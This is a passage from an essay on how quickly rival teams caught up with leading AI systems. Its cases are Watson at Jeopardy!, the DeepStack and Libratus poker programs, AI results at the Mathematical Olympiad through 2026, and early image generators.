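A fairer comparison used questions from TREC, a US research competition for which both older systems had been designed. They scored below 50% on these questions, while DeepQA scored just over 60% after a few weeks of adaptation. Its lead shrank from more than 35 percentage points to more than 10, and it used components from both older systems to reach that score. PIQUANT had ranked only among the top three to five systems at TREC, so DeepQA's lead over the best system may have been even smaller.

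No other team appears to have built a serious *Jeopardy!* contestant. IBM had a core team of about 20 people, and Carnegie Mellon University, the most obvious challenger, was helping it. The university's researchers took part from the beginning, according to its *Watson Wins Jeopardy Challenge* (2011).

Watson's large lead is hard to reconcile with Hanson's argument that breadth keeps leads small. *Jeopardy!* covers almost every subject, and Watson combined more than 100 techniques, none of which dominated. IBM's team ran over 5,500 experiments to improve them. Hanson expects this kind of gradual progress, yet it put Watson far ahead. Christiano's argument fits better, because hardly anyone else was investing in the task.

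Watson had no rival, so it is hard to say when other systems caught up. By 2010 it could answer roughly 70% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly if it had to attempt them all. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a single neural network with no separate search or scoring programs, had correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, without looking anything up. The questions were different, so the scores don't prove that GPT-3 matched Watson, but they suggest that a completely different design, which OpenAI had not built to beat Watson, had reached a similar level within about a decade.

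IBM had considerable control over both contests. It chose its opponents, and for *Jeopardy!* it agreed with the producers to exclude clues that used pictures or sound or needed special instructions from the host. It stopped after one major public win in each game. Other competitors in chess kept going, so we know at least roughly when they caught up with Deep Blue, but there was no similar competition after Watson to provide such a date.

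### Watson in medicine

The Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale* (2011) reported that IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres. The TREC experiment gave some reason for optimism, since DeepQA had adapted to new questions within weeks. But those questions had short factual answers that IBM could use for training and checking, whereas doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a patient and may not find out for years whether they chose well.

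MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson-based system to advise cancer doctors, then shelved it without putting it into clinical use. The University of Texas audit that disclosed the cost covered contracts and spending and expressly excluded any assessment of the technology. In 2018, the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM had trained largely on hypothetical patients.

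IBM set up a division called Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion buying companies, mostly for their medical data and software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's main data and software products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. By then "Watson" was a brand name for many different products, so their failure is weak evidence of how good DeepQA was at trivia. But IBM's lead at *Jeopardy!* had not given it a lasting lead in medicine, even with eleven years and billions of dollars to build on it.

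## Poker and weather forecasting: several teams arriving within months

IBM had little competition at *Jeopardy!*, but in computer poker two university groups had been competing for a decade before either could beat professionals at no-limit poker, where bets have no fixed size. DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, finished its matches against professional players on 12 December 2016. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, completed its winning match seven weeks later, on 30 January 2017.

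Both programs played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. If neither player folds, the better hand wins, but a player with bad cards can also win by betting heavily enough to make the opponent fold.

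Before the deal, one player must place a fixed bet called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

### Why looking ahead isn't enough

No-limit poker is similar in size to Go, with about 10^160 decision points compared with 10^170, but it is difficult in a different way because each player has cards the other can't see. If a player bets only with the best possible cards, the opponent will learn to fold to every bet. The right way to play one hand therefore depends on how the player would have played all the other hands they could have held.

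This breaks the kind of search that works in chess. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem. Suppose a program chooses first, in secret, and looks one move ahead. It assumes the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an average value of zero, so the program might as well play rock every time, and an opponent who notices can beat it by always playing paper.

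Poker programs instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against anyone if the players alternate seats. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it would lose than an equilibrium strategy would, when each faces the opponent that best counters it.

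### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to approximate an equilibrium came from Alberta in 2007, when Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation. A program plays against itself and keeps a running score, called regret, for each action at each decision point. Regret measures how much better the program would have done by always taking that action there. The program then chooses its actions by a rule called regret matching:

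probability of an action = its positive regret / sum of all positive regrets

If no action has positive regret, the program chooses among them with equal probability.

Suppose at one decision point raising has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding 0. The program will raise with probability 3/4, call with probability 1/4 and never fold. On the next round of self-play, on average, raising loses one chip, calling wins three, and folding neither wins nor loses any more chips.

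| | Raise | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret so far | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of choosing it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Result of choosing it this round | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| New regret | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| New probability | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The program's average result this round is 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0. Raising did one chip worse than that average, so its regret falls by one. Calling did three chips better, so its regret rises by three, and the program will now call twice as often as it raises.

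The example omits the "counterfactual" part of the algorithm, which weights each change in regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it. This weighting lets a program that has almost stopped raising still learn how to play after a raise, in case raising becomes a good idea again.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point. The program can therefore work on each decision point separately, which makes very large games manageable. The upper limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves it. If both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. This guarantee covers only the average strategy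 over all rounds, and the strategy from the last round may be much worse.

Even so, the whole game was too big to solve. The Alberta team worked on limit poker, in which bets have a fixed size, and simplified it by treating similar cards as identical, a technique called abstraction. The simplified game had about 1.6 trillion states, roughly 100 times as many as earlier methods could handle. Solving it took less than 14 days on four processors, hardware that many other groups could afford.

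### Ten years of competition

By then, poker programs were already playing each other in organised competitions. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* describes a contest at Alberta with five entrants, including an 11-person team from the host university. Carnegie Mellon's program beat only the last-placed entrant. According to the University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*, that program had built on ideas the Alberta group published in 2002.

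Carnegie Mellon had caught up by 2010, when its program Tartanian4 won one of the two no-limit divisions and Alberta took three of the six first places across all games. The list of results from the University of Alberta (2010) also shows that competitors needed little money. The winners of both two-player limit divisions entered under their own names, not a university's, and finished ahead of Alberta's programs.

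The entrants increasingly used the same algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation. In 2012 a member of the Alberta team wrote in IEEE Spectrum that several other teams used it or another way of finding an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019 that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of the algorithm.

Ten teams entered the annual computer poker contest in 2016. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 had won the most chips in two-player no-limit poker but came third in a second ranking, which eliminates the weakest program after each round. UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* later corrected this to first place in both rankings.

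This competition provides the best measure of a lead in no-limit poker before DeepStack and Libratus. Baby Tartanian8 beat the next two programs by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb per hand. Its margin over the runner-up was about a quarter of what a professional would call sizeable.

None of these programs could beat strong professionals at no-limit poker. In 2015 another Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four of the ten best specialists in the two-player game and lost by 91 mbb per hand. Luck affects poker results so much that even this large margin fell just short of statistical significance.

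### How DeepStack and Libratus played

The older programs worked out a complete strategy for a simplified game in advance, then fit the real game to it. If an opponent bet $150 and the strategy covered only bets of $100 and $200, the program treated the bet as one of those. DeepStack and Libratus could work out a new strategy during the hand.

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) uses a method called continual re-solving. It keeps two lists as it plays. One gives the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far. The other gives an upper limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each pair they might hold. Whenever DeepStack has to act, it uses counterfactual regret minimisation to find a strategy that keeps the opponent within those limits. It takes one action from that strategy, updates the lists and discards the strategy.

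DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. A neural network estimates what each possible pair of cards would be worth after that. Because these values depend on how both players reached the position, the network takes as input the probability of each hand either player might hold, the shared cards and the size of the pot. The researchers trained it on about 11 million random poker situations that they had solved, without any human games. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes for its own moves. This restriction gives up the mathematical guarantee behind the method, but lets the program act in under five seconds with one ordinary graphics card.

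Libratus still had a complete strategy, the "blueprint", which it mostly followed in the first two betting rounds. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that from the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand in much more detail. It couldn't do this in isolation, because an opponent could exploit a strategy that assumed they would keep playing as they did in the blueprint. In its calculations, Libratus therefore let a simulated opponent choose, for every pair of cards they might hold, between entering the new, more detailed game and taking what those cards were worth under the blueprint. This pushed Libratus towards a strategy that gave the opponent no reason to prefer the new game.

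Experiments on small poker games, where the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, show why the precaution matters. In one experiment, solving the last round without the precaution raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while solving it with the precaution lowered exploitability to 10 mbb. In another, calculating a new reply to an unexpected bet, instead of rounding the bet, lowered exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb.

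Libratus also improved overnight by calculating replies to some of its opponents' opening-round bet sizes. It selected the sizes that they had used often and that were furthest from those its strategy already covered.

Working out strategies during play accounted for most of the advantage over other programs. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, so the two were about level. The version with real-time solving won by 63 ± 28. DeepStack's developers had reached much the same idea, and both teams say they did so independently.

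### Two tests against professionals

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 November–12 December 2016 | 11–30 January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four specialists in the two-player game |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Prize money | C$8,750 for the best three | US$200,000 shared by all four |
| Winning margin | 492 mbb per hand | 147 mbb per hand |

The margins suggest that DeepStack was much stronger, but it also faced weaker opposition. Brown and Sandholm objected that its opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker. Most of them also had little at stake, because only the top three won anything.

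Only 11 of the 33 players finished the 3,000 hands Moravčík and colleagues had asked for. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack beat these 11 by an average of 394 mbb per hand, compared with 486 against all 33 players. The other 22 must therefore have lost about 740 per hand, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. The best of the 11 lost only 70 per hand, which was not statistically significant.

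The adjustment for luck uses DeepStack's own estimates of each position's value to subtract the effect of lucky cards, and it introduces no bias even if those estimates are wrong. It reduced the standard deviation of DeepStack's result by 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so 3,000 adjusted hands gave about the same precision as 133,000 ordinary ones.

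Libratus had stronger and better-paid opponents, and it beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm calculated a 0.0002 probability of such a result by chance, but they treated the hands as independent. Over the 20 days, the players looked for weaknesses and Libratus fixed them at night, so the conditions of play changed during the match. The four players were also a small sample of the world's specialists.

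Libratus had beaten the best earlier program by a wide margin, and Brown and Sandholm complained that no one had shown that DeepStack could beat any leading public program. Moravčík and colleagues doubted that such matches would reveal much, because a program can beat particular opponents and still be easy to exploit. They used a test in which a simple adversary sees the probabilities behind a program's decisions and tries to exploit them. The adversary could win between 3,302 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand against three programs from earlier competitions, at least four times what it would have won if they had folded every hand, but it lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack.

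This is good evidence that DeepStack was much harder to exploit than the older programs. But the adversary chooses each move as if nobody will bet again, so a stronger adversary might have found weaknesses that this one missed.

DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals within seven weeks of each other, but neither team reported a match between the two programs, so nobody can say which was stronger or by how much. DeepStack was the first to beat professionals at the two-player no-limit game by a statistically significant margin. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes Libratus's win as the first over *top* humans.

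### Why the two teams finished so close together

Poker programs improved quickly, but neither Carnegie Mellon nor Alberta gained a clear lead. Carnegie Mellon's programs went from losing by 91 mbb per hand in 2015 to winning by 147 less than two years later, against human players of the same class who had prepared differently. If Alberta had not been working on the game, Carnegie Mellon's Libratus might now be remembered as another AlphaGo.

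The most obvious reason the teams finished so close together is that they had been reading each other's papers. Libratus used CFR+, a faster version of the 2007 algorithm that Alberta had already used to solve limit poker almost perfectly. Its method of safely solving the rest of a hand built on two earlier papers, one by three future DeepStack researchers and the other by a group that included Moravčík and Schmid. DeepStack, in turn, used ways of grouping similar cards and limiting bet sizes that Sandholm and his colleagues had helped develop. The teams may have taken the final step independently, but they were building on largely the same earlier work.

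The annual competition also helped by fixing the rules, so programs from different universities could play each other, and by showing everyone which approaches were winning. Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes in Libratus's blueprint by looking at what the best programs in earlier competitions had done.

Low costs probably explain why so many teams could compete, but they don't explain Libratus, which used about 15 million core hours of computing, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That is equivalent to one processor core running for 1,700 years. Alberta reached the same milestone with a different design, so it did not need to match that amount of computing.

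Poker fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2, in which the pieces were scattered around the field and only one team knew how to put them together. The pieces were just as scattered in poker, but two teams put them together in the same winter. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that large leads are possible.

Poker also shows that one team doesn't always gain a large lead in a field with little money. It was a narrow problem that attracted mainly university groups and hobbyists, and Hanson's and Christiano's arguments both allow for a large lead in such a field. Go was similar until DeepMind arrived with a much larger team. No company seems to have made a comparable effort in poker before 2017, so we can't tell from the close finish whether Alberta and Carnegie Mellon would have kept up with such a company.

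### Pluribus and later programs

Carnegie Mellon's Libratus had always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the early rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), also from Carnegie Mellon, presents a method that looks only part of the way ahead, as DeepStack did, and uses a tiny fraction of the computation that earlier leading programs needed.

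Brown, who had joined Facebook's AI laboratory by then, and Sandholm used a modified version of this method in Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit poker in 2019. Where its search stops, Pluribus lets each player choose between four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A strategy that works against only one of these will do badly when an opponent switches to another, so the search favours more balanced strategies.

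With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a game in which several people each pick a point on a ring and try to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one, their points may end up next to each other. The researchers therefore judged Pluribus by whether it beat good players.

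Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing Pluribus in groups of five. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand after an adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. It also won an average of 32 mbb per hand against two other professionals, who each played alone against five copies of it. These results are less certain than Libratus's because both margins are only about twice their standard errors.

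Pluribus was also cheap to train. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours, about 1/1,200 of the computing used for Libratus, and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. At that price, rivals could easily catch up if they knew how to build the program. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of the main algorithms but withheld the code, because people play poker for money and could use it to cheat.

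It's unclear how long others took to match Libratus or DeepStack. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes an open-source program for the two-player game that beat two public programs, Slumbot and OpenStack. Its developers believed it was the first strong open-source program for that game, five years after Libratus. But a 2016 version of Slumbot did badly in Alberta's exploitability test, so beating Slumbot doesn't show that DecisionHoldem matched Libratus or DeepStack.

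Carnegie Mellon has the best claim to a long lead in no-limit poker. It won the main competition in 2014 and 2016, beat specialists in 2017 and moved on to six-player games in 2019. The size of its lead is unknown for most of that time. The only direct measurement, from 2016, showed a small lead, and DeepStack interrupted Carnegie Mellon's run of firsts less than a year later.

### Comparing weather models

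Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because forecasts have practical value and teams can check them against the actual weather. A machine-learning weather model learns from past records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions, and an error in the first can affect all the rest.

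To measure a lead in weather forecasting, teams would have to forecast the same dates and score the results against the same observations. They would also have to agree on what to measure, since one model might be better at predicting temperature three days ahead and another at predicting rainfall ten days ahead. Dated scores from the weather models are needed to show how close those teams have been, since the seven weeks between DeepStack and Libratus apply only to poker.

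## Competition mathematics: from one silver medal score in 2024 to many gold ones

Every July, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems for some of the world's best school students. AI companies can use the same problems as a common test before anyone has had time to train a model on the solutions.

Students attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Markers award up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns very little, but an incomplete proof can earn some points. About 8% of contestants receive gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The organisers set the medal boundaries after marking, so gold takes more points when the problems are easier. The gold boundary was 29 points in 2024,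 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

### AlphaProof's silver medal score

Google DeepMind (called DeepMind until 2023) announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that two systems had together solved four of that year's problems. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things.

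Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions and gave each full points. The total of 28 was one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The systems had much easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while a student has nine hours for all six.

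### How AlphaProof finds a proof

The formal language was Lean, in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Suppose you want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. You start with a = 2m and b = 2n, and need to find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. You might first propose k = m + n. The remaining goal is then 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which Lean can confirm by algebra. If you propose k = m instead, you can't finish the proof, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

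Proving a theorem in Lean is therefore a bit like playing a game alone. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a proof step, and you win when nothing remains. This let Google DeepMind reuse AlphaZero's method:

1. Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate ordinary problems into Lean. It started with about a million problems, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal ones. Even a faulty translation can be useful, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove whatever it says.
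2. A language model proposes proof steps, and a search explores the promising ones. If the problem asks for a number, the system first generates candidate answers, then tries to prove or disprove each.
3. When Lean accepts a proof, training makes the model more likely to choose similar steps again. It can then solve harder problems, which provide further proofs to learn from.
4. Faced with an olympiad problem it can't solve, AlphaProof generates variations on that problem and trains on them. If the original is about all whole numbers, for example, a variation might be about even numbers only, and its proof might contain an idea that also works in general.

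The first three steps took place over the weeks before the olympiad. The fourth happened during the contest, which helps explain why some problems took days.

In AlphaGeometry 2, a program with fixed rules of geometry derives whatever it can from the given facts. When it can get no further, a language model suggests adding something to the figure. On the 2024 olympiad's geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem. It could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

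### Who else was close in 2024

Google DeepMind's lead in points is unknown, because no other laboratory appears to have published a score on the 2024 problems. Gowers called one of the constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". His surprise suggests that the result was ahead of the trend, but he may not have known about other companies' private work.

The closest rival to Google DeepMind's silver-medal system may have been another system the company tested, which reasoned in ordinary language and did not need problems translated into Lean. The company said the results showed great promise but gave no score.

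Publicly available models were still well behind a year later. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that none of the models it tested reached 40% (about 17 points) on the 2025 olympiad. The problems were different from those of 2024, so this doesn't measure the gap exactly. But it suggests that an outsider could not have matched AlphaProof in early 2025 just by paying for a chatbot.

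### Two gold scores within three days

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think.

Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, rather than AlphaProof's method. The models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose, within the students' time limit. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, attributed the result to general advances in reinforcement learning and to giving the model more computing power while it works on a problem. Google's model was a little more specialised, since the company had given it a collection of good mathematical solutions and some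 general hints about olympiad problems.

The companies disagreed about the timing of OpenAI's announcement. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said his company had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results first and the students to get their share of attention. According to the Australian newsletter The Sizzle, OpenAI had stayed out of the official process. OpenAI said it had permission to publish that Saturday. Because the dispute was about publicity, the fact that OpenAI announced its score two days earlier is not evidence that its model was ahead.

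Calling the results "official" overstates how formally they were marked. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs. Google's result had stronger confirmation because the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, endorsed its score of 35 points. But he also cautioned that the organisers couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (Himalaya Times, 2025).

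Some of the olympiad's markers were unhappy with how companies sought grades for their AI proofs. One recalls in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking markers to assess proofs on the spot. There were no formal rules for AI entries. Another, in *IMO 2025* (2025), calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best, because a few markers' opinions are not the same as the olympiad's full procedure.

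These complaints are good reasons to be careful about the exact scores and conditions, but weaker reasons to doubt that the models could solve the problems, because both companies published the models' proofs for anyone to check.

Other developers reported results on the same problems, and two of them did use Lean.

| System | Developer | Announced | Reported result | Form of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
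| Experimental reasoning model | OpenAI | July 2025 | 35 points | Prose |
| Gemini Deep Think | Google DeepMind | July 2025 | 35 points | Prose |
| Seed-Prover | ByteDance | July 2025 | 30 points by the deadline, and a fifth problem solved later | Lean |
| Aristotle | Harmonic, an American start-up | July 2025 | Five problems solved | Lean |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek | November 2025 | Five problems solved | Prose |

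ByteDance's score by the deadline would have earned silver. DeepSeek built its model for mathematics but trained it to write and check ordinary prose, and released the model's parameters.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, and seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. On 22 July, two days after it ended, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect 42 points too. Xiaohongshu runs the social network known in English as RedNote. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the smallest of a family of three.

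According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, that the rules prohibited human help, and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. If so, the procedure was stricter than in 2025. But the public evidence comes from the companies. The International Mathematical Olympiad's closing notice, *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), congratulates the students but doesn't mention AI, and the organisers do not appear to have confirmed either score publicly.

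Other perfect scores came from outside that process. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents marked the answers for him.

Anthropic described its own test in more detail in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem without tools. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance, and gave each seven points. This is still a company's test of its own product, but solving every problem four times is better evidence of reliability than solving each once.

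Results could vary between tests of the same model. Das reported 42 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it scored only 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a comparison by Cline, which makes a coding assistant. A DeepSeek model reached a gold score in that comparison for 12 cents. Some recent models were far behind, such as GLM-5.2, which scored 21, eight points short of gold.

By July 2026, the olympiad could no longer show which of the top teams was ahead, because a model that barely solves all six problems gets the same 42 points as a much stronger one. One team may have had a large lead in mathematics, but detecting it would take a harder test.

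### How long catching up took

The dates for the IMO give these catch-up times, counted from Google DeepMind's announcement on 25 July 2024:

| What a rival had to do | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Equal the first result (28 points) | OpenAI's 35 points, 19 July 2025 | Just under 12 months |
| Equal Google DeepMind's current best (35 points) | The same result | Just under 12 months |
| Offer others a usable system that equals the first result | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 16 months |

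The first two times are the same because OpenAI matched Google DeepMind's old and new scores in the same contest. By announcement date alone, OpenAI reached 35 points first.

Twelve months is an upper limit on the lead, since the olympiad takes place only once a year. A rival could have reached AlphaProof's level in February 2025 but had no new IMO problems to show it on until July. Results on the American national olympiad, however, suggest that the gap closed late. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that no model did well on it at first in March 2025, but that Deep Think's results had improved a great deal by May. The article therefore treats the July scores as the next step in a visible trend.

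The problems change every year, so 35 points in 2025 is not necessarily a better result than 28 in 2024. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of its year, while the 2025 models left one problem unsolved. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finished one point below the gold boundary and the 2025 models finished exactly on it, so AI had hardly improved relative to the students. The clearer progress was that the 2025 models needed hours instead of days and did not need anyone to translate the problems for them.

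The 16-month figure for a usable system relies on DeepSeek's own report, and its model came out four months after the 2025 problems became public. The same caution applies to SU-01, a later model with only about 30 billion parameters. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* reports that it scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad, but solutions and discussions of those problems were online by then and could have entered a model's training data. SU-01 also scored 35 on the 2026 American olympiad, where the gold boundary was 25, so it probably hadn't just memorised old solutions.

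### When general models end a specialist's lead

In Go, rivals caught up with DeepMind by rebuilding its program from published papers. OpenAI reached its gold score in mathematics with a different approach from AlphaProof's, almost four months before Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's full method in *Nature* in November 2025. Keeping the details private for longer would have made little difference to OpenAI.

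Twelve months is therefore a poor measure of how hard AlphaProof was to copy. The closest thing to a test is that ByteDance and Harmonic built strong Lean systems within about a year, with only Google DeepMind's brief outline to go on. These systems had their own designs, so they weren't reproductions, but they suggest that AlphaProof's approach was within reach of other well-funded teams.

The case also makes it harder to say whether a lead is contested, because a narrow problem can receive a lot of investment even when hardly anyone is working on it directly. In 2024 companies were spending billions on general-purpose models, and better reasoning in those models also meant better mathematics. Yet a search for companies with large teams building olympiad provers might have found very few, and AlphaProof's lead would have looked as uncontested as Watson's at *Jeopardy!*.

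This fits Christiano's argument that heavy investment shrinks leads, if investment in general models counts. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because a single general method produced a large improvement in a field that had seemed to need its own system. But he expected such a method to put one team far ahead, whereas several companies had this one and used it to catch up with the specialist.

Google DeepMind would probably have replaced AlphaProof as its olympiad entrant even without rivals. By 2025 its general-purpose model had scored higher than its specialist system had the year before, and the company could also sell that model for uses other than olympiads.

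Specialist mathematics systems are more exposed to competition from language models than some other specialist systems. Language models can learn mathematics from the enormous number of textbooks, exercises and proofs that people have written. Protein structure has been harder for them, perhaps because much of the evidence consists of measurements.

Lean proofs are still easier to check than prose proofs, however well prose systems score at the olympiad. A prose proof can contain a subtle mistake, so somebody has to read it, and a long one may take an expert days. A mathematician explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that with a Lean proof, the computer checks the logic and a person only has to make sure that the statement means what it should. This is why companies have kept building systems that write Lean proofs. The start-up Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why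 to Checking Everything* (2026) that its prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students, eight of them within the exam time.

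## Image and video generation: how OpenAI's early lead was lost

In 2021, OpenAI gave the first widely admired demonstration of AI that makes images from a written description. In 2024, it did the same for AI that makes long, realistic videos. People will pay for images and video, and both times rivals soon had products that anyone could use. OpenAI shut its video service in 2026.

### How diffusion turns noise into a picture

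Most of these systems use diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts.

To make the result follow the text more closely, the program can predict the noise twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerate the difference:

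guided prediction = n₀ + w × (n₁ − n₀)

Here n₀ is the prediction without the caption, n₁ is the prediction with it, and w sets how strongly the caption affects the result. If n₀ is 0.2 for some pixel, n₁ is 0.3 and w is 5, the program uses 0.7. A higher w makes the pictures match the caption better but look more alike.

### From DALL·E to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021 but never released the full model. DALL·E built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. By December OpenAI had a better system that used diffusion. In *GLIDE* (2021), human raters preferred the new system's pictures to DALL·E's for photorealism 89% of the time and for matching the caption 71% of the time, even though DALL·E could make many pictures for each caption and keep the best.

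DALL·E 2 followed on 6 April 2022. Its paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), reports that raters slightly preferred GLIDE for photorealism but strongly preferred DALL·E 2 for the variety of its pictures.

Google announced Imagen on 23 May, less than seven weeks after DALL·E 2. In Google's own test, raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL·E 2's, both for quality and for how well they matched the text. Seven weeks is very little time to design, train and test a model of this size, so Google had probably started work on Imagen well before it saw DALL·E 2.

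| System | Date | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | People OpenAI invited from a waiting list |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Nobody outside Google |
| Midjourney | July 2022 (open beta) | Anyone, through the chat service Discord, with a subscription after a short free trial |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Anyone, by downloading the trained parameters for free |

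OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022. By then the public had been using Midjourney for eleven weeks and Stable Diffusion for five. Midjourney was a self-funded company with about a dozen employees, so few people would have considered it a serious rival beforehand.

It's less certain that Stable Diffusion's first version was as good as DALL·E 2, because the independent comparisons came later. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) gives Stable Diffusion an average photorealism score of 3.30 and OpenAI's newer DALL·E 3 a score of 2.75. Raters also found DALL·E 3 less photorealistic than DALL·E 2, but they rated its image quality high, at 3.98. OpenAI's safety measures may have made its pictures look less like photographs.

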